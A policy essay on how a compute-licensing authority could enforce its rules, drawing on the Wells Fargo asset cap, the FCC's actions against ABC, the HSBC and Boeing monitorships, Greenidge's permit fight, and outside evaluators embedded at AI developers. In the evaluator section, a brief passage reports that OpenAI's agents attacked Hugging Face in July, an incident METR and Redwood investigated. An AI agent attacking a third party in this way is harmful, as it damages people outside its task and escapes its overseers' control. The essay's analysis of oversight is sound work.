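The Federal Reserve issued its own consent order against Wells Fargo on February 2, 2018. It said the bank had put growth ahead of managing its main risks and that serious problems had not been properly reported to the board of directors. The order barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its total assets at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could still take deposits and make consumer loans (Federal Reserve, *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo*, 2018).

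Every director had to sign the order. The Federal Reserve also announced that the bank would replace four directors that year, but the order itself did not require this, according to *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss. The memo calls the enforcement action unprecedented.

The cap applied to total consolidated assets, meaning those of the parent company and its subsidiaries combined, so Wells Fargo could not avoid it by moving loans from one subsidiary to another. Within 60 days, the bank had to send the Federal Reserve plans for better board oversight and risk management. Outside firms would review the work, and the cap would stay until the Federal Reserve had approved the plans and the bank had carried them out (Wells Fargo, 2018).

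Because the cap applied to Wells Fargo's total assets, the bank could choose what to cut. It planned to reduce some corporate deposits and trading assets so that its core business could keep growing, according to the Oman Observer's *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over scandal* (2018). Deposits add to a bank's assets because the bank holds or lends the money it takes in, so a bank close to its limit may have to turn new deposits away. The cap was therefore mild for the bank's customers as a whole, but it was likely to burden some corporate depositors.

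Wells Fargo expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in profit in 2018. If it had lost the same amount each year until June 2025, the total would have been between $2 billion and $3 billion. The true figure was probably higher, because the cap was set in dollars, so inflation tightened it each year, and rivals were free to take the business that Wells Fargo could not. Visbanking's *Wells Fargo regulatory burden eased as 2015 consent order is terminated* reports that the bank's finance chief, Mike Santomassimo, said on an earnings call for late 2021 that the cap constrained deposits but not loans. Executives have a reason to play down such costs to investors.

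### Why the cap lasted seven years

The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025, after outside firms assessed the bank's reforms and the regulator then assessed governance and risk management across the company itself. The order's other provisions stayed in force (Federal Reserve, 2025). Wells Fargo gave employees a special award to mark the occasion (Wells Fargo, 2025).

Part of the delay came from the size of the task. A bank can close unauthorized accounts fairly quickly, but the Federal Reserve wanted better risk management throughout a company with almost $2 trillion in assets. Judging progress was also harder than checking the bank's assets against the limit, because no single number could show that its governance had improved "sufficiently".

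More problems emerged while the cap was in force. The OCC fined Wells Fargo $250 million for failings in home lending that breached a separate 2018 order, and it restricted part of the bank's mortgage business, according to the investment site Zacks. In December 2022, the CFPB issued another consent order (CFPB, 2022), which cost the bank $3.7 billion and covered mortgages, car loans and overdraft fees, according to the news site Dodd Frank Update. Some of that misconduct may have predated the cap, but limiting the bank's size did not correct the problems in its existing business.

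The cap may also have cost the bank too little to make it hurry. The bank estimated that its first year under the cap would cost about 0.02% of its assets. It paid much more in penalties. Dodd Frank Update also lists a $1 billion fine in 2018 and a $3 billion settlement in 2020 that avoided criminal charges. Together with the 2022 order, these came to $7.7 billion.

It is hard to say how much of the change came from the cap, because over the same years Wells Fargo also replaced directors, changed its chief executive and at one point worked under eight active consent orders. No similar bank went through the same scandal without a cap, which would have allowed a comparison. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, credited management, the board and "strict supervision", according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), but he had been in charge of that supervision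 until a few months earlier. The cap probably did help the bank to finish its reforms, because it kept costing the bank money until they were complete, whereas paying a fine ends the matter. Bloomberg's *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025) called its removal a major win for the chief executive, Charlie Scharf, which suggests that investors and managers cared about it.

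### A proposal to narrow "unsafe or unsound"

Regulators may find it harder to act on this kind of misconduct in future. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed a definition of "unsafe or unsound practices", the phrase on which both the OCC's 2016 order and the FDIC's broader termination power rely. In an assessment included in the FDIC's *Annual Report 2025*, the agency's inspector general read the proposal as a shift toward real threats to a bank's solvency and away from procedural failings.

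Supporters of a narrow definition can argue that examiners should spend their time on the risks that bring banks down. But it could leave out unauthorized accounts, which harm customers without necessarily threatening the bank. Regulators could still act on violations of law, though they might have to wait until they could prove one. The inspector general found that examiners had seen the risks at Republic First Bank before it failed but had not acted effectively. After an earlier bank failure, the same office had recommended considering triggers for early action that did not depend on a bank's capital.

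A compute license should not define a serious breach by how much it endangers the operator. Thieves could copy a model's weights without the facility losing a customer, and the harm would fall on other people.

### A growth cap for a compute facility

Suppose the operator of the example facility planned to add a second gigawatt with the same costs and revenue as the first. A cap would deprive it of $10 billion a year in revenue and save it $8.5 billion in costs, a net loss of $1.5 billion a year, or about $4 million a day. Closing the existing site would waste about $22 million a day. Under the cap, all 201 customers would still have a working service. The operator would lose more with each further expansion it had to put off, while an operator with no plans to grow would lose nothing.

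A growth cap on computing would work better as a limit on total capacity, in operations per second, than as a limit on electricity or the number of chips. Newer chips do more work, both individually and per watt, so an operator could make a site much more powerful by replacing old chips without using more electricity or adding to their number. Banning replacements would gradually close the site if the cap lasted as long as Wells Fargo's, because chips last about five years and that cap lasted seven. Capacity is harder to measure than electricity, since inspectors would need to check the operator's hardware records. The limit should cover the whole company, as the Federal Reserve's did, or the operator could expand at another site.

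Just as Wells Fargo planned to cut corporate deposits, an operator under a cap might drop some of its 200 smaller customers to make room for the AI developer that already uses 70% of the site. The total would stay within the limit while more capacity went to training advanced models, possibly the activity that worried the authority most. The order could prevent this by also limiting the share that any one customer may use. To put pressure on an operator content with its current size, the order could lower the limit whenever the operator missed a deadline. A 5% cut would put about $500 million of yearly revenue at risk.

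A growth cap would not protect model weights already on the site. If the second-person check on copying were still missing, thieves could take the weights as easily after the cap as before. The authority would need to halt copying of the weights, much as the OCC restricted the part of Wells Fargo's mortgage business where it had found problems. A cap suits the slower job of reforming the managers who let the control lapse, because it gives them a reason to finish the reforms while the site keeps running.

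## Broadcasters: what happened when licenses were taken away

Ayres and Braithwaite used revoking a television station's license as their example of a threat too drastic to be believed. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which issues these licenses in the United States, rarely takes one away. But in 2026 the ABC network told a court that the possibility of losing its stations' licenses was already changing what it broadcast. If ABC was right, an authority that almost never revokes licenses can still use that power to get a lot from licensees, including things that have little to do with the license conditions.

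### How a station can lose its license

The FCC has milder sanctions than revocation. *Broadcast Law and Regulation* (Bittner, 1982) lists the FCC's enforcement powers in an order much like the enforcement pyramid: letters, cease-and-desist orders, fines, short-term renewals, and finally refusal to renew and revocation. A short-term renewal keeps the station on the air but brings it up for review sooner.

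Television licenses normally last eight years. Under the test in a notice that the FCC (2026) published in May, the agency must renew a license if, during the last term, the station served the public interest, committed no serious violations, and showed no pattern of abuse through smaller ones. If the station falls short, the FCC can still renew with conditions or for a shorter term. To refuse renewal, it must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and find that no mitigating factors justify a lesser sanction. The old license stays in force while the case is pending, so viewers don't lose the station during that time.

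A compute license could also have a fixed term, so that the authority could regularly review the operator without first accusing it of anything. Eight years would be too long, because the chips last about five.

After refusing a renewal, the FCC offers the channel to other applicants. This works for broadcasting because the channel is scarce and the government controls it. At a compute facility, most of the value is in the buildings and chips, which belong to the owner, so a new licensee would get little unless it also acquired them.

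### Stations that hid their owners

Some early cases involved owners who had hidden their role from the regulator. The trade magazine Broadcasting (1940) reported in February that the FCC had issued revocation orders against six Texas radio stations. The FCC said its investigation had found that a minister, James Ulmer, secretly controlled one of them, in Tyler. Five of the orders were to take effect on February 24 unless the stations asked for a hearing, so a station that received an order would not necessarily lose its license. The magazine also mentioned that the FCC had recently revoked the license of a station in Yuma, Arizona.

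The FCC refused to renew the license of another radio station, WOKO, for a similar reason. Between 1934 and 1942 the station's filings named the nominal holder of 240 shares instead of the real owners, according to a court opinion reprinted by NAB (1946), the broadcasters' trade association. The FCC did not find that the concealment had affected any of its decisions. An appeals court sided with the station, holding that the agency could not destroy a licensee's investment unless the public interest required "such a drastic step" (NAB 1946). The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 1946.

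The operator of the example facility also concealed from its regulator that it had gone five months without a second-person check on copying model weights. Under the reasoning that prevailed in WOKO's case, the authority could act on the concealment without proving a theft. That is probably the right rule for a license that depends on the operator's own reports. But it would also let an official threaten an entire site's license over an omission that made no difference, so the authority would need lesser sanctions for minor omissions.

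### The early review of ABC's stations

ABC and its parent company, Disney, own eight television stations, whose licenses were due to expire between 2028 and 2031. On April 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) issued a three-paragraph order telling them to apply for renewal within 30 days. An FCC rule allows this when an early application is "essential to the proper conduct of an investigation". The agency said that it was investigating possible violations, including unlawful discrimination, and that an early review would also let it check more broadly whether ABC had met its public interest obligations.

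The day before, President Trump had called for ABC to fire Jimmy Kimmel, a late-night host who had joked about him and his wife. Trump had questioned the network's right to a license as early as 2020, and his attacks escalated from September 2024, when he objected to how its journalists moderated a presidential debate. After Kimmel commented in September 2025 on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC then temporarily suspended the show, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press noted in its comments on the license review.

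ABC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2026), filed when the company sued in August, describes two years of pressure. In January 2025 FCC staff dismissed a complaint about the debate against ABC's Philadelphia station. Carr revived it within days, after becoming chairman, and it was still pending 19 months later. Staff had also dismissed a challenge to the license of Fox's Philadelphia station on the same day, but the agency did not revive that one. In October 2026 an appeals court ordered the FCC to respond to an advocacy group that wanted the full commission to review the Fox dismissal, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Tells FCC To Respond In Fox Philly License Case*.

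The discrimination inquiry began in March 2025. ABC said that by August 2026 it had answered more than 600 requests and handed over more than 12,900 pages. In July 2026, ABC chose not to broadcast a presidential address on its main network. Trump called for revocation during the address, and Carr said the FCC would consider ABC's decision in the license review.

On November 25 Judge Loren AliKhan issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the review. NPR's *U.S. Judge rules FCC violated ABC's free speech rights to please Trump* (2026) reports that she counted eleven times in two years that Trump had called on the FCC to strip ABC's licenses, and wrote that Carr had taken the president's rhetoric "as his marching orders". Despite that headline, the ruling is not final, and the judge found that ABC was likely to prove retaliation. TV Tech's *FCC Chairman Carr Remains Defiant Despite Court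 Striking Down ABC License Review* reports that Carr said the FCC would appeal and was moving against broadcasters on "dozens of different fronts".

### The FCC's reasons and the objections

The FCC's best argument is that a broadcaster's right to free speech does not protect it from an investigation into discrimination. If it did, a network could avoid scrutiny of its hiring by criticizing the president. The agency told the court that an injunction would "only hobble" its work on serious allegations, according to MediaPost's *FCC Urges Judge To Throw Out ABC Suit Over License Renewal*. Carr had also told Congress that ABC's answers were deficient. If they were, the FCC had a reason to take a stronger step than sending another letter.

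But a renewal application seems unlikely to add anything to such an investigation. WABC-TV, the network's New York station, argued in its *Objection to Unlawful Early Renewal* (2026) that the FCC could get the same information by other means. The advocacy group Free Press pointed out that other broadcasters had settled discrimination cases without any threat to their licenses. Sinclair, for example, agreed to pay $100,000 in a race discrimination case brought by the federal employment commission.

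Before the week of its order to ABC, the FCC had not demanded an early license renewal for more than half a century. It sent a similar order to a smaller company, Bridge News, the day before ABC's. ABC quotes a law firm's report that many people suspected the FCC of doing this so that ABC could not call its own order unprecedented.

Freedom Bunker's *Biden Judge Freezes Carr's War On ABC* (2026), a post on a partisan site that quotes the opinion at length, says AliKhan treated the choice of the "harshest" available tool, after it had gone unused for so long, as support for her finding of pretext. This is a problem for any agency that keeps a severe power in reserve, like the central banks and oil regulators that Ayres and Braithwaite admired, which almost never used their greatest powers. Such an agency might have a sound reason for finally using one and still appear to be singling someone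 out. It can reduce the problem by publishing, well before any dispute, the circumstances in which it would use the power.

The two sides also disagreed about when a court could step in. Shridhar (2026), in *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, explains that the FCC argued Congress had let only the appeals courts review its orders. ABC answered that the agency could avoid review by never reaching a decision. ABC also argued that the FCC could not lawfully grant a renewal until 30 days before a license expired, so an early hearing could only go against the stations or drag on. The judge allowed the case to proceed.

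### Pressure without a decision

ABC said in its filings that no political candidate had appeared on its talk show *The View* since the FCC opened an inquiry into the program in February 2026. It said its staff now considered whether the agency might later cite an invitation as a reason not to renew ABC's licenses. ABC also streamed the president's July address on its digital news service, which it said it would not ordinarily have done. NPR reported that the network put Kimmel's interview with a Democratic Senate candidate on YouTube instead of television.

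ABC had to show harm to win its injunction, so it had a reason to emphasize these changes. Outsiders can easily check the absence of candidates from *The View*, but would find it harder to verify ABC's explanation. The pressure didn't stop the network from keeping the address off its main channel or going to court. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democratic commissioner, called the agency "a paper tiger whose threats crumble when challenged" (Commander, 2026, *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC licenses as commissioner praises ruling*).

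But many licensees never challenge a threat. ABC cites the radio station KCBS, which reportedly demoted a popular anchor and cut back its political programming after the FCC investigated its reporting on immigration agents. A company that needs the agency's approval for a merger has even less reason to fight. TV Tech's *FCC Orders Early Review of ABC-Owned Broadcast Station Licenses* (2026) lists Verizon, Paramount, Nexstar, Charter and AT&T among companies that agreed to abandon diversity efforts to get deals approved. The FCC got those concessions by withholding approval, which is easier than revoking a license.

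A licensee does not have to think revocation likely in order to fear it. Suppose revocation would cost the owner of the example facility half of the $44 billion it spent on the site, because it could sell the rest. If it thinks there is a 2% chance of this, the expected loss is:

0.02 × $22 billion = $440 million

Suppose an official hints that the operator should drop one of its 200 smaller customers, perhaps a company whose AI model criticizes the government. If revenue is proportional to capacity, those 200 customers bring in $3 billion a year, an average of $15 million each. The operator would lose far less by dropping the customer than by running the risk, provided that giving in ended the threat. It might not, because an official who gets one favor this way may come back for another.

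The official would not have to prove a breach or explain to 201 customers why the site had closed. The customer he disliked might never find out why it had lost its service.

### Keeping warnings tied to the license

A compute authority needs to be able to threaten revocation, because otherwise it would have to go straight from polite requests to formal proceedings. But every warning should have to name the license condition at issue, the facts that suggest a breach, and what the operator must do to end the matter. The FCC's April order mentioned discrimination but gave no facts about it. It also reserved the right to look into the public interest generally, so ABC could not know what would satisfy the agency.

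Section 558(c) requires an agency to give a licensee notice and a chance to fix the problem before it moves to withdraw, suspend or revoke a license. The rule does not cover demands for early renewal, though these can lead to much the same result. A compute law could extend it to early renewals and any other review that puts the license at risk. The law could also limit license conditions to matters such as security and accident reporting, because a general duty to serve the public interest would let officials act on their opinions of a customer or its models' output.

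Operators would also need a way to challenge a review when it begins, because if they had to wait for a final decision, the agency could keep the threat in place for as long as it liked. But an operator with a real security gap could then sue to gain time. To limit this, Congress could let emergency safety orders take effect at once, with a court hearing soon afterwards, while allowing judges to pause slower reviews of the whole license.

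Informal remarks are harder to control. AliKhan refused ABC's request to forbid "any actions, formal or informal" meant to coerce it, because the network had not specified what future threats might be, according to Hindustan Times' *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses*. Her order stopped one proceeding but left Carr free to keep talking about the others. A public log of political officials' contacts with the authority about particular licensees would not prevent private remarks, but it would make a hidden request riskier for the person making it. In ABC's case, the president and Carr made most of their threats in public, which gave the judge much of her evidence.

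## Settlements and outside monitors: HSBC and Boeing

Unlike the FCC's order to ABC, a settlement lists what the company has to do. The company and the authority agree on the list, and the company keeps operating while it carries out those duties, often with an outside monitor checking its work. The British bank HSBC had a monitor for five years after it settled with the US Justice Department in 2012. The aircraft maker Boeing settled in 2021 without a monitor, and three years later prosecutors decided that it had broken the agreement.

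### Decrees, orders and deferred prosecutions

A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. If the company breaks it, the other side can ask the judge to hold the company in contempt and fine it. An agency issues a consent order itself, as the Federal Reserve did with Wells Fargo, and decides whether the company has complied. If it hasn't, the agency can usually seek fines or impose tighter restrictions.

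Under a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a criminal charge and then put it on hold, typically for two to five years. The company admits to a statement of facts, pays money and promises reforms. If it keeps its promises, prosecutors ask the court to dismiss the charge; otherwise, they can take the company to trial and use its admissions against it. These agreements usually let prosecutors alone decide whether the company has breached the terms. A judge has to approve the delay, but appeals courts have left judges little room to question the terms. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors promise not to pursue the case, so normally no judge is involved.

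A compute authority would probably rely mostly on consent orders, which don't require a crime and leave enforcement to officials who know the site. A deferred prosecution puts pressure on a company only if it believes prosecutors would go to trial.

### How a monitor works

In cases handled by the Justice Department's Criminal Division, the company normally proposes three candidates for monitor, and officials choose one or ask for more names. Monitors are often former prosecutors who bring a staff of lawyers and accountants. The company pays them and must give them access to its records, premises and employees, apart from legally privileged material. The monitor sends the company and the prosecutors a first report with recommendations, then follow-up reports, usually once a year. The company has to adopt each recommendation or propose another way to reach the same goal, but the monitor cannot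 punish it for going slowly.

Monitors are expensive compared with other consultants but cheap compared with closing a large site. Suppose the example facility had to pay for 30 people working 2,000 hours a year at $500 an hour:

30 × 2,000 × $500 = $30 million a year

That is less than the cost of closing the site for a day and a half.

### HSBC

HSBC admitted in December 2012 that its American bank had failed to maintain an effective program against money laundering. Drug traffickers, including Mexico's Sinaloa cartel, had moved at least $881 million through the bank. Between 2006 and 2010 it had failed to properly monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican business. The group had also routed payments through the United States for customers in Iran, Sudan and other countries under sanctions. HSBC forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties,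 about $1.9 billion in all, and signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement.

Many people asked why prosecutors had not sought a conviction. *Too Big to Jail* (2016), a report by the Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, published internal documents showing that the Justice Department's money-laundering section had recommended prosecution and that senior officials had overruled it. Those officials worried, among other things, that a conviction could cause HSBC to lose its American charter. Britain's finance minister, George Osborne, had also warned the chairman of the Federal Reserve in a letter that prosecuting the bank could endanger financial stability. The report was a partisan attack on a Democratic administration, but the attorney general, Eric Holder, had himself told senators in 2013 that the size of some banks made them difficult to prosecute because of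 the possible harm to the economy. He later backed away from the remark.

A conviction would not have automatically ended the bank's charter. Prosecutors charged the bank with failing to run proper anti-money-laundering controls, an offense for which a charter hearing is optional. Congress meant the power to revoke charters as a threat to banks, but it seems to have helped this one avoid a trial.

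The monitor, a former New York prosecutor named Michael Cherkasky, started work in 2013. In 2015 prosecutors gave the court a summary of his findings. HSBC had made progress, but too slowly, and its culture and compliance technology were still weak. Some managers in its American investment bank had resisted critical findings by the bank's own auditors. HSBC acknowledged in its 2016 annual report that the monitor still had significant concerns about the pace of reform, had found instances of potential financial crime, and had questioned whether the bank was meeting all its obligations. In 2020 the BBC reported, from leaked bank filings, that HSBC had moved about $80 million for a Ponzi scheme in 2013 and 2014, while it was under the agreement.

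Prosecutors nevertheless let the agreement expire in December 2017 and had the charges dismissed, although they could have extended it by up to a year. They were tougher on Standard Chartered, another British bank that had settled in December 2012, and in 2014 extended its two-year agreement by three years. Extension is a useful penalty for slow progress because it costs the company money and embarrasses it without shutting down any of its operations. An authority could make extensions automatic by ending the monitorship only when the monitor certifies that the work is finished.

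The public never saw Cherkasky's full reports. John Gleeson, the judge overseeing the case, ordered the release of a redacted version of one after an HSBC customer requested it, but an appeals court reversed the order in 2017. HSBC and the prosecutors had argued that publication would show criminals where the bank's controls were weak and make employees less willing to talk. Both risks are real, but secrecy meant outsiders could not judge whether prosecutors were right to end the case.

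### Boeing

In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, but $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The three-year agreement did not require an independent monitor. Prosecutors said the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not taken part, so they let Boeing report on its own progress.

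On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew out of the side of a 737 MAX 9 in flight. That May the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing disagreed, but in July it agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million, spend $455 million on compliance and safety, and have a monitor for three years.

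Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December. He objected to a provision on considering diversity in choosing the monitor, and to the court's small role in selecting and supervising the monitor. He also thought the government's attempt to make Boeing comply had failed. In May 2025, under a new administration, the two sides returned with a non-prosecution agreement worth about $1.1 billion, including $444.5 million more for the crash victims' families. It replaced the monitor with a compliance consultant whom Boeing would hire. O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, writing that the deal did not secure the accountability needed for public safety but that he had no authority to refuse.

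It is hard to know whether a monitor would have prevented any of this. The 2021 agreement was about fraud, and a monitor appointed under it might have spent little time in the factory where workers left out the bolts that held the panel in place. But the monitor would probably have noticed a weak compliance program before its third year. Prosecutors relied on Boeing's own reports and announced a breach only after an accident drew attention to the company.

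### The limit on 737 MAX production

The FAA, which didn't have to prove a crime or negotiate a plea, acted much faster than the prosecutors. In January 2024, within three weeks of the blowout, it barred Boeing from raising 737 MAX production above 38 aircraft a month. It also put more inspectors in the factories and agreed with Boeing on six measures of how well production was going, such as the hours workers spent redoing faulty work.

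For more than a year the limit did not constrain Boeing, which was building fewer than 38 aircraft a month, partly because of a strike in late 2024. Output reached the limit in mid-2025. In October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, the FAA raised the limit to 42, and Boeing planned to seek further increases of about five at a time.

Wells Fargo got no relief from its cap for partial progress. Boeing, by contrast, could earn a few more aircraft a month at each step, and the FAA could refuse the next increase without reversing the last one. The reward was also large compared with the $3.1 million fine the FAA proposed in September 2025 for hundreds of quality violations, since a single 737 MAX sells for tens of millions of dollars. A compute authority could likewise raise an operator's permitted capacity in steps, each time inspectors confirmed a repair.

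### Do monitors reduce later violations?

There is little evidence on whether corporate monitors work. GAO reported in 2009 that the Justice Department had no measures of whether deferred and non-prosecution agreements were achieving their aims. Comparing companies with and without monitors doesn't answer this, since prosecutors tend to impose monitors on the companies they trust least. A monitor may also uncover violations that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, which makes a monitored company look worse.

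Police departments offer a partial substitute, because federal consent decrees with them usually include a monitor. *Police Consent Decrees and the Reduction in Civil Rights Litigation* (Powell, Meitl and Worrall, 2017) studied 23 police agencies and found modest reductions in civil rights lawsuits. But the government tends to step in when a department is at its worst, and some departments would have improved anyway.

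The best experiment on outside auditors concerns who pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 plants. In the treatment group, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year it also paid them for accuracy. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations.

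The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. A corporate monitor also differs from a Gujarat auditor because officials approve the appointment and the company can't hire someone more lenient next year. Still, companies nominate the candidates, so a monitor who hopes for more work has a reason to please them. A compute authority could easily copy the Gujarat system by charging operators a fee, choosing the monitor itself and paying the monitor from the fund.

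Recent American policy has moved away from outside monitors. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division told prosecutors to impose a monitor only where the benefits outweigh the cost and burden to the company. Prosecutors must consider whether another regulator already oversees the company and whether it can test its own controls. The policy also caps monitors' hourly fees, requires an approved budget and calls for regular meetings between the company, the monitor and the government. Limiting costs is sensible, since a monitor who bills by the hour has a reason to keep finding work. But relying on a company to test its own controls is risky, as prosecutors found when they trusted Boeing to report on itself.

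### The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised

Two AI developers have volunteered for something like a monitor. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Under the pledge, as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), the evaluators' job would include checking that the company keeps its safety commitments and reporting incidents. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

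The two companies then negotiated over who would control what the evaluators published. As late as October 5, both were seeking strict editorial control, according to people interviewed for Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

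Anthropic said on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving access to its internal systems to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to those systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

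An earlier METR review of Anthropic illustrates how redactions can make an outside review harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check but said that publishing the details could help others go faster. His statement, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), also described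 the review as separate from the September pledge.

Even so, METR contradicted the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. HSBC's monitor had more legal backing, but the public learned of his criticism only from summaries by prosecutors and the bank.

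On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The pilots are narrower than what OpenAI had promised. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. METR will examine one large training run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

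Apollo's access covers only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four groups can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

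The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was central to the original idea. He also reproduces Apollo's terms, which are better in one respect, since they let OpenAI redact confidential evidence but not just because a finding is unfavorable.

Both companies can still end these arrangements. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because Anthropic can revoke its authority, and adds that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, which answers part of the objection, but it needs access to the models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Reuters reported that they acknowledged that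 fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in had shaped their decisions about drafting and redaction. A monitor appointed under a license would have less reason to go easy on the developer than an evaluator that depends on being invited back, because the operator could not dismiss the monitor.

### What a monitor at a compute facility would need to see

At the example facility, the monitor would first need to find out whether anyone copied model weights during the five months without a second-person check. To do this, the monitor would compare the original records of every transfer out of the secure area with network records that the people under investigation could not have edited. The operator's own summary would not be enough. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR and Redwood received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out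 gaps.

The monitor should then test the repaired control by having someone try to copy a harmless file without a second approval. It would also need the hardware inventory, door records, records of past security incidents, and the messages in which managers discussed the missing check. To confirm compliance with a limit on computing capacity, it would need to know how many chips each customer was using and for how long. It could usually learn this without reading customers' data or finding out how their models work, so Anthropic's restrictions on METR would not hinder it much.

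Employees must be able to contact the monitor without the operator knowing, because it took tips to expose the misconduct at Peach Bottom and Hamaoka. Under a rule like OpenAI's, a worker who noticed the missing check might have had to report it in front of the managers who were hiding it.

The authority should receive the monitor's full report, and the public should receive a redacted version that states what kind of evidence was removed and whether the conclusions depend on it. The operator could keep security details and trade secrets out of the public version only. The consent order should specify what happens if the monitor reports that work is late, such as a longer monitorship or a lower capacity limit, so that officials don't have to choose between doing nothing and going to trial.

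## Computing sites that kept running during permit disputes: Greenidge and xAI

An operator that won't settle can fight the authority in court, often for years. The operator may care more about whether the site can run in the meantime than about who eventually wins. Two American computing businesses have kept running through disputes over air pollution permits. Greenidge, a bitcoin-mining plant in New York State, stayed open on its old permit after the state refused to renew it. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX now owns, ran gas turbines for its data centers without permits.

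### Greenidge's refused renewal

The Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake burned coal until 2011 and reopened in 2017 as a 107-megawatt gas power station. In 2019 its owner began using some of the electricity to mine bitcoin, earning the currency by running huge numbers of calculations. The plant's permit under the Clean Air Act, the main federal air pollution law, allowed it to emit greenhouse gases equivalent to 582,525.5 tons of carbon dioxide a year. These figures come from Dinolfo (2024), *Greenidge Generation LLC v New York State Dept. of Envtl. Conservation*, the opinion of the trial judge who later heard the case.

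The five-year permit was due to expire in September 2021, and the company applied that March to renew it on much the same terms. But a 2019 climate law required New York agencies to consider whether a permit would interfere with the state's emissions targets. The Department of Environmental Conservation was still working out how to apply this requirement, and one of its engineers told the company that the policy changed "quite often". In March 2022 Greenidge offered to cut its permitted emissions by 40% by the end of 2025 and to stop emitting carbon by 2035.

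The department refused the renewal on June 30, 2022. It found that bitcoin mining had raised the plant's emissions and that the company had given no justification for exceeding what the climate law allowed. Greenidge replied that it was fully complying with its existing permit, according to WSKG (2022). If so, notice and a chance to correct a breach would not have helped, because the state was applying a new standard.

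The Greenidge plant stayed open because of a state rule on license renewals (Public.Law, *N.Y. State Administrative Procedure Act Law Section 401*). An operator that applies for renewal on time keeps its old license until the agency makes a final decision. If the agency refuses, the license lasts until the deadline for challenging the refusal in court, or a later date that the court sets. Greenidge asked for a hearing in July 2022, and the refusal became final only in May 2024, when the department issued its *Decision of the Regional Director* (2024). The company sued that August. A judge temporarily barred the state from closing the plant, and the state then agreed to let it run until the court ruled.

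On November 14, 2024, Dinolfo held that the department could refuse a permit on climate grounds and had reasonably found this one inconsistent with the state's targets. But he annulled the refusal because the department had not considered, as required, whether something justified keeping the plant open anyway. He sent the application back to the department, and the old permit stayed in force.

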